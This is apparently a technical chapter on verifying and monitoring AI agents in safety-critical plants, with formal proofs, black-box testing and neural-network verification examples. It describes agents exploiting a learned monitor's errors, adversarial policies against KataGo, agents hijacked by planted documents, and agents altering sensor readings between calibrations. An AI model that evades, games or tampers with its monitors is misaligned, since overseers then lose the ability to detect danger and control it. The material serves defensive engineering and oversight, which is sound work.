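The aircraft system ACAS X chooses its advisories from a table that is too large to verify directly. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) counts 29,212,664 regions in the table, across five variables. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) gives at least half a trillion cases to consider.

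For each advisory, Jeannin and colleagues worked out the safe region, meaning the situations in which following the advisory prevents every near collision. They then compared this region with the situations in which the ACAS X table gives that advisory, so they did not have to check the cases one at a time.

Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more. Jeannin and colleagues assume that the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of the force of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate. For an aircraft that starts in level flight, the least height it can gain in t seconds is

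½at² until it reaches the climb rate v, and vt − v²/(2a) after that

Here a is about 8 feet per second squared and v is 25 feet per second. The aircraft reaches its climb rate after 3.1 seconds and has gained 100 feet, the vertical limit for a near collision, after 5.6 seconds. The horizontal limit is 500 feet, so if another aircraft approaches head-on in level flight at the same height, with a closing speed of 400 knots, the climb must begin while the two are at least 4,250 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, the distance rises to about 7,600 feet.

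A pilot who climbs harder than the advisory requires passes even higher above the other aircraft. The slowest permitted climb therefore determines the safe region, and the proof covers all the other ways of obeying the advisory. Jeannin and colleagues checked their proofs with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each logical step. They also found cases where the version of ACAS X at the time gave an advisory that conflicted with their theorem.

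These proofs assume that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at a constant vertical speed. An agent-controlled drone that manoeuvres breaks this assumption, as the drones in Londner's simulations broke the assumptions of TCAS.

Cleaveland and colleagues relax the assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two players. In some of their models the other aircraft may change its vertical speed, and in one it may turn. They prove that, from certain situations, the aircraft with ACAS X always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whatever the other aircraft does within its limits. These limits are needed because no strategy can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable. For a drone, such a limit could become a contract, enforced by a flight controller that caps vertical acceleration whatever the agent requests. The theorem guarantees only that a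 safe manoeuvre exists, so the pilot or autopilot still has to choose it.

Proofs like these take a lot of work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the earlier ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human effort, and presents a method that derives the formula for a safe region automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) compares two versions of such a formula for ACAS X. One refers to every future moment, which makes the proof simpler but the formula slow to evaluate. The other divides the situation into cases that a computer on the aircraft can check quickly.

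### Learning the rules of a sealed monitor

None of these methods works if nobody knows the monitor's rules. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, in *Black Box Checking* (1999), asked how to test whether a system with an unknown structure satisfies a given property. Their answer combines learning, model checking and testing. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, describe the steps:

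1. A learning program sends sequences of inputs to the system and records the outputs. From these it builds a hypothesis, a diagram of states that reproduces the recordings.
2. A model checker looks for a sequence on which the hypothesis violates the property.
3. If it finds one, the program tries that sequence on the real system. If the violation also occurs there, it is a genuine fault. If not, the hypothesis is wrong and the learning program corrects it.
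4. If the hypothesis satisfies the property, a testing program looks for sequences on which the real system behaves differently. Any difference also goes back to the learning program.
5. The process ends when the testing program finds no more differences.

Engineers could try this on a test bench with an identical copy of the tank's monitor. Once a minute they would send it a reading below 90 or a reading of 90 or above, and record whether the monitor holds the inlet open. The learning program's first hypothesis might have a single state in which the inlet is always open. A high reading disproves it, because the inlet closes a minute later. The program keeps adding states until it has 12, one for each value of the timer. Engineers can then combine the resulting state diagram with the agent and search the product.

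The weakness of this approach is that it is hard to know when to stop testing. Pellen and colleagues note that nobody can be sure of a learned model without a strong assumption, such as a limit on the number of states the system has. With such a limit, an established set of tests called the W-method guarantees that a system that passes and has no more states than the learned model gives the same outputs as the model for every possible sequence of inputs (*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, 2026).

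A sealed monitor may have extra states that the hypothesis lacks. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests grows in proportion to

S² × I^(e+1)

where S is the number of states in the hypothesis, I is the number of possible inputs, and e is the number of extra states that engineers want to allow for. The tests have to try every sequence of e + 1 inputs from each known state. The table gives the number of those sequences for each known state.

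| Hidden extra states | 2 inputs | 10 inputs | 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 200 |
| 1 | 4 | 100 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,000 | 8 million |
| 3 | 16 | 10,000 | 1.6 billion |

With 10 inputs, 3 hidden states and 20 known ones, the formula gives about 4 million tests, which would take 46 days at one test a second. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) describes repeating the tests for increasing numbers of states, but each additional state multiplies the work by the number of inputs.

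Suppose the tank's monitor has an undocumented feature that locks the inlet shut after the third trip, so it has 26 states instead of 12. Even with only two inputs, the W-method would need about 33,000 sequences for each known state to guarantee finding the other 14. A technician who suspected a lockout could find it in about 35 minutes by tripping the monitor three times. Knowing how such equipment usually works can therefore save more effort than using a faster computer.

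Engineers also rarely have to learn the whole system. Elkind, Genest and colleagues consider systems in which some components are fully specified and others are unknown in *Grey-Box Checking*. At a plant, engineers would know the limiter, the wiring and the old controller, so they would only have to learn the monitor.

### How large a monitor the learning tools can handle

Pellen and colleagues tested black-box checking on 77 models of real software, including Bluetooth devices, servers for secure connections and industrial controllers. Where the tools could learn a complete model, checking every hypothesis during learning needed, on average, only 3.4 percent of the queries to find faults that checking only the finished model needed.

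On some of the simpler systems, they also compared black-box checking with tests derived from the specification alone. Black-box checking found every fault in every repetition, after an average of 260 queries. The specification-based tests found faults for about 70 percent of the violated properties, after an average of 1,498 tests.

The tools could not completely learn all 30 industrial controllers in the hardest group, but they still found 94 percent of the safety violations. One controller had 3,966 states, but hypotheses averaging 29 states were enough to show that it violated 5 of its 17 required properties.

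A system with a few thousand states can be too large to learn in full but still small enough to search for faults. Such a search can rule out an unsuitable pair of agent and monitor, but it can't prove a pair safe, even if it finds no violation.

The tests also ran on simulated systems, which respond immediately. A monitor with timers would be much slower. If each of 260 queries took 15 minutes, the search would last 65 hours. Engineers could save most of that time by speeding up the test unit's clock, but a sealed monitor may not allow it.

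### What trials without a failure can establish

When the agent is too complex to model, engineers can run it many times with a copy of the monitor and count the failures. If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

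If 300 runs produce no failure, the failure rate is probably below 1 percent. To support a rate below one in 10,000, engineers would need 30,000 runs without a failure. The same rule applies to time in service. If a plant operates for 20 years without an overflow, overflows probably happen less than once in about seven years. To support a rate below one in 1,000 years, the plant would need to operate for 3,000 years without an overflow.

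The rule requires the runs to be independent and typical of real use. The earlier agent with a goal of 88 never trips the monitor from a starting level of 76 but trips it twice from 75. A thousand simulated runs from 76 would all pass without a trip, but they would only repeat the same trial. With random starting levels, about half the runs would trip the monitor, and engineers would almost certainly notice the problem within ten runs.

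The need for a random sample also limits what large simulations can establish about rare conflicts. In the NASA study of drones and TCAS, about 343,000 simulated encounters led to an advisory, but never before the drone had entered the recommended region. The rule of three would put the rate of early advisories below about one in 114,000 if those encounters were a random sample of the ones drones will meet, but they came from simplified simulations and were not.

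Engineers can make better use of a limited number of runs by starting many of them close to the trip point, where conflicts are most likely. They must then weight the results by how often those situations occur in service. Könighofer and colleagues caution that testing can often reveal failures but cannot prove that there are none. Sampling therefore works best for assessing progress and performance, while a limiter and a contract provide the proof of safety.

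### What an update to the agent invalidates

Updating the agent affects each kind of evidence differently, even though the monitor stays the same.

| Evidence | After an update to the agent |
|---|---|
| Safety proof from a contract | Still valid if the limiter and the plant are unchanged |
| Search of the product | Engineers must repeat it with the new agent |
| Learned model of the monitor | Still valid, unless the new agent can send inputs that the tests left out |
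| Runs without a failure | The count starts again from zero |

An agent updated every week can never build up 30,000 runs in service, so evidence about it has to come from simulation or a proof that does not depend on its parameters.

Gordon looked for kinds of learning that preserve a proved property, so that it doesn't have to be checked again. In that study, the agents' plans are diagrams of states and permitted actions, and learning changes the diagrams one step at a time.

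- Removing a permitted action, or making its conditions stricter, preserves every property, including progress. If the lander's transmitter breaks, for example, deleting the "transmit" action needs no new proof.
- Adding an action, or loosening its conditions, can break either kind of property.
- Redirecting an action to a state that the agent could already reach preserves the safety properties Gordon studied, but it can break progress.

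Removing actions from a plan cannot invalidate a proved property, because the property holds for every sequence of actions the plan allows, and removal can only eliminate sequences. But it can leave the agent with nothing to do, so Gordon advises checking that the plan is still useful.

The tank illustrates redirection. Suppose the agent with a goal of 86 learns to hold the level at 84 instead of raising it. The level never goes anywhere it didn't go before, so the change cannot cause an overflow that the old agent would have avoided. But once the level reaches 84, it now stays there and never gets to 86.

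Gordon proves these results for changes to a single plan, which may be a joint plan that several agents share. An agent beside a fixed monitor changes only its own plan, so engineers have to work out how each change affects the product. Removal remains safe because the pair can do only what both parts allow, so taking options away from the agent cannot give the pair new ones. Redirection may have a different effect in the product and needs a new check.

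When a change makes a new check necessary, Gordon's methods recheck only the parts that the change could affect. One of them was up to half a billion times faster than starting again, though the experiments used small diagrams. Retraining a neural network can change its proposals in thousands of states at once, removing some behaviours and adding others. Engineers should treat such an update as adding behaviour, and repeat every check that depends on what the agent does.

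In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) argues that training an agent first and verifying it afterwards is too brittle for agents that keep adapting, and proposes building verification into learning. The agent would keep a set of models that all fit the data collected so far, and accept an update only if a proof shows an improvement under every model. For the tank, the set might include models with a weak outlet or a sensor that reads a few points low, and the engineers could include the monitor in each model.

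Such methods exist for small problems with a fixed dataset, but Delgrange notes that they need a lot of data and do not scale to general settings. Until they scale, a plant can keep the last verified agent in service, test each new version against a copy of the monitor, and switch only when the new version has passed the same checks.

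## When the installed monitor is itself a learned model

The safety proof for the tank depends on knowing that the monitor trips at 90, but some installed monitors have no such rule that engineers can look up. A factory robot may stop when a neural network detects a person in a camera image, and a company may block traffic that a trained classifier labels as an attack. Once the supplier has trained such a model and fixed its parameters, it is called a frozen model, and the plant can't edit it, just as it can't edit a sealed box of relays.

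Engineers know much less about a frozen model than about a fixed-logic monitor. Training adjusts the model's thousands or millions of parameters together, and engineers cannot tell from reading them when the model will intervene. They rely instead on a measured miss rate, the share of dangerous situations in which the model failed to act. That rate depends on both the model and the situations, which the old operators or the old controller produced.

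Grosvenor and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained on summer images, which may behave differently once the leaves change colour, even though nothing important has changed. They also cite a 2024 assessment by the US nuclear regulator that lists several ways learned systems fail, including changed data, rare inputs and the lack of an independent way to know the right answer. The last of these makes it impossible to count a monitor's misses.

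### How a new agent changes the miss rate

Suppose a monitor misses 0.5 percent of dangers in common conditions and 10 percent near the limits of the process, where it had few training examples. If a share q of all dangers arises near the limits, then

miss rate = (1 − q) × 0.5% + q × 10%

| Who runs the process | Dangers near the limits | Misses in common conditions | Misses near the limits | Overall miss rate |
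|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old operators | 2% | 0.49% | 0.20% | 0.69% |
| Agent that works near the limits | 40% | 0.30% | 4.00% | 4.30% |

The monitor is now about six times as likely to miss a danger, although its parameters have not changed. If the agent also raises the number of dangers from one a year to ten, and nothing else protects the plant, the average time between accidents falls from about 145 years to a little over two.

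This prediction depends on the 10 percent figure, which engineers may know only roughly. If the supplier tested the monitor on 1,000 dangers from the old operators' time, only about 20 of them arose near the limits, and the monitor missed about two of those. With two misses in 20, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 1 to 32 percent. The miss rate with the agent could then be anywhere from 0.8 to 13 percent.

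### Why an optimising agent does worse

The 4.3 percent figure is based on the assumption that the agent's choices near the limits are unrelated to the monitor's errors. Changes in the weather or raw material might fit that assumption, but an agent that learns from reward does not, because the monitor's errors affect its reward. Training teaches the agent to avoid safe actions that the monitor blocks, since they lose it reward, and to repeat dangerous but productive actions that the monitor lets through, since they gain it reward.

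Suppose a second tank has the same delays as the first, but its monitor is a learned model that estimates the level from a camera image and trips when the estimate reaches 90. The monitor's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and depend on the foam and ripples that different pump and valve settings produce. If an agent picked one of 100 combinations of settings at random, the error would be zero on average. But if it chooses the combination with the lowest estimate, the reading will be about 5 points too low, because the lowest of 100 independent, normally distributed errors is about 2.5 standard deviations below the average.

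The monitor then trips at a true level of 95, which halves the highest safe rate of rise, just as raising the trip point to 95 would. If the agent could choose from 1,000 combinations, the reading would be about 6.5 points too low. The monitor therefore protects the tank less well against an agent that searches more combinations.

The agent can exploit the monitor's errors without knowing that the monitor exists or aiming to defeat it. Freezing the model makes this easier, because an error the agent has found once remains there. The plant's records may even look reassuring, because interventions become rarer as the agent settles where the monitor fails to react, just as they would if the agent were keeping well away from danger.

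Training the agent against a faithful copy of the monitor and penalising each trip usually helps when the monitor has fixed logic, but with a learned monitor it gives the agent thousands of chances to find the monitor's errors and a reward for finding them. Engineers can reduce this effect in a simulator, where they know the true level, by penalising overflow far more heavily than a trip. They could also use a method such as Q-learning on executed actions, which gives the agent no incentive to seek out the monitor's errors, although it may still encounter them.

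In an experiment by Saunders and others, which Langlois and Everitt cite, an agent did exploit such errors in a learned filter. Research on games provides more evidence. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained agents against a frozen version of KataGo, a Go program that plays better than people do. The agents did not play Go well, but they won more than 97 percent of their games by leading KataGo into serious blunders. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained agents.

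Those agents were rewarded for beating KataGo, whereas a plant's agent is rewarded for production, so the pressure on the plant's monitor is weaker. The results still count against relying on a monitor's good average performance, because KataGo played excellently on average and still had other weaknesses after its known ones were repaired.

### Turning a collision-avoidance table into neural networks

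ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X intended for large drones, is a well-documented case of engineers replacing readable safety logic with neural networks. Its horizontal logic was originally a table that scored five advisories in each situation: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A situation consisted of the distance between the aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lost their vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

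Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. A thinned-out version still needed more than 2 gigabytes, while older certified aircraft computers required one below about 120 megabytes. They trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores, with a heavier penalty for errors that could change which advisory ranked best. The network needed only 2.4 megabytes. Its top-ranked advisory differed from the table's in about 2.4 million of the table's 120 million situations, or 2 percent.

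One large network took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup, so the team trained 45 small networks instead. Each covered one of nine times until loss of vertical separation, paired with one of five previous advisories. The team tested successive versions in 10 million simulated encounters that included sensor noise.

| Version | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed turn |
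|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 67% | 2.7% |
| First set of 45 networks | 1.85 | 57% | 4.8% |
| Final set of 45 networks | 1.45 | 65% | 3.1% |

The final networks were about as safe as the table on average, and the small difference in near collisions could be due to chance. The networks did better in some encounters because their scores vary smoothly, while the table uses the score of its nearest entry. Julian and colleagues caution that simulating even millions of states cannot guarantee that the networks behave correctly in every possible state.

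### What Reluplex proved about single networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, had already looked for such guarantees in an early prototype of the 45 networks. Each network had 300 internal ReLU nodes, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For any fixed choice of which nodes pass numbers on, the network is a linear formula. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, so no computer can try them all.

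Reluplex searches for an input that breaks a stated property:

1. It writes the network and the opposite of the property as a set of linear equations and limits, plus the rule for each ReLU node.
2. It looks for numbers that satisfy the equations, and lets some of them break a limit or a ReLU rule for the time being.
3. It repairs the broken rules one at a time. If the same node keeps causing trouble, it splits the problem into two cases, one in which the node passes its number on and one in which it outputs zero.
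4. If it finds numbers that satisfy everything, they are a counterexample. If every case leads to a contradiction, the property holds for all inputs in the range.

The method usually had to split on only a small part of the nodes. These were some of the results:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set bound | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
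| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | Proved for all |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was weak left, the network advises weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

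The 41 proofs in the first row took about four and a half days of computing. The counterexample in the last row was a real disagreement between the model and the table, and simulations had also revealed it. The team planned to correct it by retraining, which is not possible once a model is frozen.

Another property was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is distant and slow. It failed in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Engineers who check a learned monitor therefore also have to work out which properties it should have, and they can learn little about that from a sealed model.

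These results concern the network's output at a single moment. A proof that the network advises a turn does not establish that the turn is early enough, or that the next advisory will not reverse it. Katz and colleagues left these questions to later work.

### Collisions in the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the networks and the moving aircraft together. They assumed conditions that were easy for the system, with perfect sensors, a drone that followed each advisory exactly and at once, and another aircraft that flew straight at a constant speed.

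The method works backwards from a collision, starting with every situation in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other. It calculates where they could have been one second earlier, runs the networks on those earlier situations, and keeps only the ones in which the advisory would have led to the collision. If repeating this step leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, about 10 nautical miles, a complete encounter exists in which the system fails.

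To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks. They tried to prove the rounded system safe in all conditions, but usually found collisions in less than a minute. When they replayed these encounters without rounding, the aircraft still collided.

In one encounter, a slow drone meets a fast aircraft. The networks advise a turn as soon as the other aircraft comes within range, but the drone is too slow to get clear. A longer range might prevent this. Bak and Tran also suggest a "do not turn" advisory, since "clear of conflict" leaves the drone free to manoeuvre. An engineer who couldn't add that advisory would have to build a similar restriction into the agent.

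In another, more worrying encounter, a faster aircraft is catching up from behind, and the drone is already moving away from the other aircraft's path. The networks advise a turn back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened without them. Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of safety, which compares near collisions with and without the system over many encounters, can hide such cases.

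In a third case, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the other aircraft passes from −180 to +180 degrees. Both angles are directly behind the drone, but the network receives them as opposite extremes. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

They did prove the rounded system safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second. The proof covered 3.7 million groups of situations and took 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 feet a second, they found another collision in the original system. All these results concern an early prototype under simplified conditions, so we can't tell from them how often a later version of ACAS Xu would fail.

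### What verification can do now

Verification tools have improved greatly since 2017. In July 2026, thirteen of them took part in an annual contest that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One test gave each tool 116 seconds per question to answer 186 questions about single ACAS Xu networks, based on the ten properties from the Reluplex study. Three tools answered all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. Some of these questions had originally taken days to answer or gone unanswered.

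Another test comes closer to the closed loop because its calculations include the controller and the process. It uses safety certificates, which are networks that label each state of a process as safe or unsafe. The tools had to check that the states labelled safe form an invariant, like the one that proves the tank safe. Three tools settled all 12 questions, half with a proof and half with a counterexample, but the processes had only two to six state variables.

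Networks that classify images are harder to check. In one set of 60 problems, each about whether slight changes to a picture could alter a network's label for it, the best tool solved 38. The organisers had chosen difficult problems, including 18 that a leading tool had earlier failed to solve within 1,000 seconds. That tool ran out of time on only 5 percent of the larger collection from which the problems came.

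The tools also make mistakes. The fourth-place tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Engineers would be wise to check an important result with a second tool. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to supply a proof that another program can check.

A plant can use such tools only if the supplier discloses the network's parameters and the monitor's task can be written as a formal property. "The level stays below 100" is easy to write this way, but "the image contains a person" is not, because no formula defines what a person looks like. In a survey of methods for groups of robots, Garg and colleagues rate learned certificates as offering safety guarantees in theory but not in practice.

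### Staying within the old conditions

The simplest way to keep a learned monitor's measured miss rate valid is to restrict the agent to the conditions in which the old operators worked. Engineers can enforce this with a limiter. In the earlier example, the miss rate stays at or below 1 percent only if no more than about 5 percent of dangers arise near the limits.

The old conditions are hard to describe. A limiter can keep the tank's level and inflow each within its old range, but the agent may still combine them in a new way. If operators used a high inflow only when the tank was nearly empty, the monitor's training data won't include a high inflow at 80 percent full, even though it includes each value separately. The limiter therefore has to restrict combinations of values, and the plant needs detailed records to determine which combinations occurred before.

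The restriction may also be impractical. An agent could stay within the conditions of Bak and Tran's proof by never flying slower than 1,000 feet per second (about 590 knots), but most drones can't fly that fast. A limiter also doesn't remove the errors the monitor makes in familiar conditions, and the agent can still find them.

A program that detects unfamiliar inputs is more flexible. It compares what the monitor receives with records from the old operation and returns control to the old controller when the match is poor. Suppose it recognises 80 percent of the dangerous situations near the limits in time for the old controller to prevent the accident. If its failures are unrelated to the monitor's, the miss rate falls from 4.3 percent to

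60% × 0.5% + 40% × 20% × 10% = 1.1%

The monitor's estimates of its own uncertainty are a poor substitute for this program. Grosvenor and colleagues note that such estimates become less reliable when the data change, which is when they are most needed.

An agent can also learn to exploit the detector's errors. If the agent loses reward each time the detector returns control to the old controller, training favours behaviour that leads to unfamiliar situations the detector misclassifies as familiar. Engineers can reduce this problem by training the agent without the detector and adding it afterwards. The agent will then trigger the detector more often, so the old controller must be able to take over regularly without disrupting production.

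### Measuring the monitor again

Engineers always need to measure the monitor's miss rate again with the new agent. They can run the agent with a copy of the monitor in a simulator, where they know which situations are dangerous, and count the misses. Real plants produce too few dangerous situations to measure the rate, and nobody would create them on purpose. The simulator must also reproduce what the monitor senses, which for a camera-based monitor includes foam, glare and dirt on the lens.

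The rule of three applies here to the number of dangers, not the number of hours. A test with only 50 dangers would have an 11 percent chance of showing no misses even if the true miss rate were 4.3 percent.

Engineers should measure the monitor's misses with the finished agent, because an agent halfway through training may have found few of the monitor's errors. They have to repeat this after every update to the agent. If they use the misses to retrain the agent, the next test needs new situations, or it will only confirm that the agent has learned the old ones.

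Random tests can overlook rare errors. Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters, in 100 batches of 1.5 million. Each batch contained about 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but when their altitudes were converging, only about one encounter in 21 million ended in a collision. In the same-altitude simulations, the fastest drone to collide was flying at 452 feet a second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882.

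The backward search has another advantage for a sealed monitor: it requires running the network but not reading its parameters. Engineers could in principle apply it to a copy on a test bench. But if the copy processed one query per second, even one query for each of the 3.7 million groups in Bak and Tran's proof would take 43 days. The method also requires a small number of inputs, which rules out a monitor that uses a camera.

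### Adding a simple second monitor

Engineers can also leave the learned monitor in place and add a fixed-logic one. For the tank with the camera, this could be a float switch that closes a separate valve at 92 percent. The agent would no longer benefit from finding a setting that the camera misreads, because the float does not depend on the image. Engineers could also calculate the switch's limits, as they did for the original tank.

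If the second monitor fails on 1 percent of dangers whatever the conditions, the two together miss

4.3% × 1% = 0.043%

This calculation is wrong if both monitors are weak in the same conditions. Suppose the second one misses 1 percent of dangers in common conditions and 20 percent near the limits, which makes 8.6 percent overall with the new agent. Multiplying the two overall rates gives a combined miss rate of 0.37 percent. But the correct calculation treats the two conditions separately:

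60% × 0.5% × 1% + 40% × 10% × 20% = 0.8%

The true figure is more than twice as high, even though the monitors fail independently within each condition. A second learned model with similar training data would probably have this problem, while a device that measures something else and follows a simple rule is less likely to have it.

The second monitor will also trigger some unnecessary interventions. This is a minor problem for a float switch but can be a major one where no simple rule identifies the danger. For example, no simple rule can recognise people near a robot, so the second monitor might be a laser scanner that stops the robot whenever anything comes within a metre. That would protect people the camera misses, but it would also stop the robot for every passing trolley.

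## When the agent works against the monitor

An agent that learns from reward can come to exploit a monitor's errors without aiming to defeat the monitor. Other agents may deliberately try to defeat it, because it keeps them from reaching their goals or because an attacker controls them. Some guarantees hold even against these agents, but others fail once the agent stops behaving as it did in tests.

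### Three kinds of opposition

An indifferent agent, like the tank's agent that always fills towards 99, ignores the monitor. It trips the monitor often, but the timing of its trips is unrelated to the monitor's weaknesses.

A hindered agent has a goal it could achieve better if the monitor intervened less. Training on production can give an agent such a goal, as described earlier, even though the agent gains nothing from an overflow.

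A hostile agent tries to bring about the hazard that the monitor guards against, or to get something it can get only if the monitor fails. It may be misaligned, meaning that training left it with a goal its developers did not intend. Or an attacker may have taken it over, for instance by planting instructions in a document it reads.

A language model that was indifferent in every test may turn hostile during a job after reading a single planted document. Testing the agent beforehand can't rule this out, so engineers should plan for a hostile agent wherever outsiders can write something it will read.

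### Which guarantees survive

The earlier proof that the tank never overflows covers every sequence of requests the agent could make, so it applies to a hostile agent as much as to an indifferent one. It does require that the monitor and limiter control every inflow, that the readings are true and that nobody can remove the monitor's authority. The same is true of shields. According to Könighofer and colleagues, a shield's guarantee lasts as long as the shield stays in use, and it requires a model that includes everything in the environment relevant to safety.

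Those conditions are harder to meet when the agent works against the monitor. A sensor that drifts by accident will probably drift slowly, and regular calibration can catch it. If a hostile agent could alter the readings, it could change them just before it filled the tank and restore them before the next calibration.

Other proofs assume something about the agent, and they hold against a hostile agent only if something other than the agent enforces the assumption. For example, the tank's limit on the net rise holds if a limiter enforces it, but not if the engineers rely on the agent's training. The proofs about ACAS X cover a drone that deliberately steers towards an airliner only if the drone stays within the manoeuvres the proofs assume.

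Proofs of progress often depend on the agent doing its job, but a hostile agent can do nothing. Sprague and Ögren's behaviour trees avoid this problem with a time limit. However, they also require that the agent never cross the safety margin in a single step, and a limiter would have to enforce that condition on a hostile agent.

A monitor's measured failure rate is an average over the situations in the test, so it no longer applies when an agent chooses the situations. A hostile agent needs to find only one danger that a fixed monitor misses, and can then try to recreate it.

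The rate of physical faults is a partial exception. In the earlier example, hidden valve faults arose 0.02 times a year. Even an agent that provoked demands without pause could cause no more than 0.02 overflows a year this way, or one every 50 years, because the valve works until a fault develops. This limit assumes that the agent can't wear out the valve and never runs the tank while technicians have bypassed the monitor. If it did run the tank during bypasses, one bypass a year could mean one overflow a year.

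| Guarantee | With an indifferent agent | With a hindered or hostile agent |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that covers every sequence of actions | Holds if the monitor checks every relevant action, has true readings and keeps its authority | Holds if the agent also has no way to change those conditions |
| Proof that assumes something about the agent | Holds while the assumption is true | Holds only if something outside the agent enforces the assumption |
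| Measured failure rate | Holds while the agent creates situations like those in the test | Does not hold |

### The reference monitor

Computer security has dealt with deliberate opponents for much longer than industrial safety has dealt with AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the conclusions of a panel that advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. The panel found that the designers of existing computers had expected only accidents, so their controls could contain a programming error but could not withstand a user who set out to defeat them. The designers of many plant monitors probably made the same assumption, since they were guarding against broken equipment and human mistakes.

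The panel recommended building security around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. It set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking:

1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. The system must always invoke it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applies these conditions to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But the operating system handled tasks such as input and output for these programs, and it mostly ran with the memory check suspended, which broke the second condition. The whole operating system could not serve as the reference monitor either, because it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check.

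The tank's monitor easily meets the third condition because it compares one reading with one number. It fails the second if the agent can use the rinse line, and the first if the agent can change the trip point. A frozen neural network fails the third condition even if nobody can alter it.

Anderson's conditions are not enough for a plant. A reference monitor receives each request directly from the program, but a plant's monitor has to infer danger from sensors. Even if it is tamper-proof, always active and simple, it can fail because an agent has influenced what it measures.

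Anderson explains why attempts to break in cannot replace the third condition. Teams of experts had broken into every system they were known to have tried. Their success revealed flaws, but a failed attempt would have left it unknown whether the system was secure. The same limit applies when a plant asks experts to attack its monitor. Anderson also saw little chance of securing a finished system if its designers had not planned for security. Engineers with a fixed monitor have to add protection afterwards, so their best option is to reduce what the agent can reach.

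### What a monitor can enforce by watching

Even a perfect reference monitor cannot enforce every rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers monitors that observe the steps of a running program and stop it before a forbidden step. Firewalls and most security features of operating systems belong to this class. Schneider's argument has three parts:

1. The monitor observes only the run in progress, so it must be able to judge each run by itself.
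2. It cannot know the future, and the program might end at any moment. It must therefore stop any run that is unacceptable so far, even if later steps could have put things right.
3. It has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all three requirements is a safety property. A monitor of this kind can't enforce any other sort of rule exactly.

The monitor therefore cannot force a hostile agent to make progress. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent an online seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except delivering the service. It cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting altogether. Similarly, the tank's monitor can keep a hostile agent from overfilling the tank but cannot make the agent fill it.

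The monitor also cannot track the flow of information, for a different reason. Suppose an agent reads a salary file and then sends the message "Meeting at three". The message may be harmless, or "three" may be a code for a high salary. Telling which requires knowing what the agent would have sent if the file had contained a different number, and the monitor observes only one run.

What a monitor can do is enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak along with many harmless actions. Schneider's example forbids sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states:

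| State | Reading a file | Sending a message |
|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allowed, and the state changes to "file read" | Allowed |
| File read | Allowed | Stops the program |

This rule would stop the agent from announcing a real meeting. Newer systems are more selective. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that tracks which earlier events each event depends on, even across several agents, and can base its rules on that history. Such a system might allow messages that do not depend on the salary file.

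### Events that the monitor cannot stop

A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties because it cannot control the event that violates them. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can stop the program, but time keeps passing and the wait can still exceed the limit. If the rule counted program steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it by stopping the program before it reached the limit.

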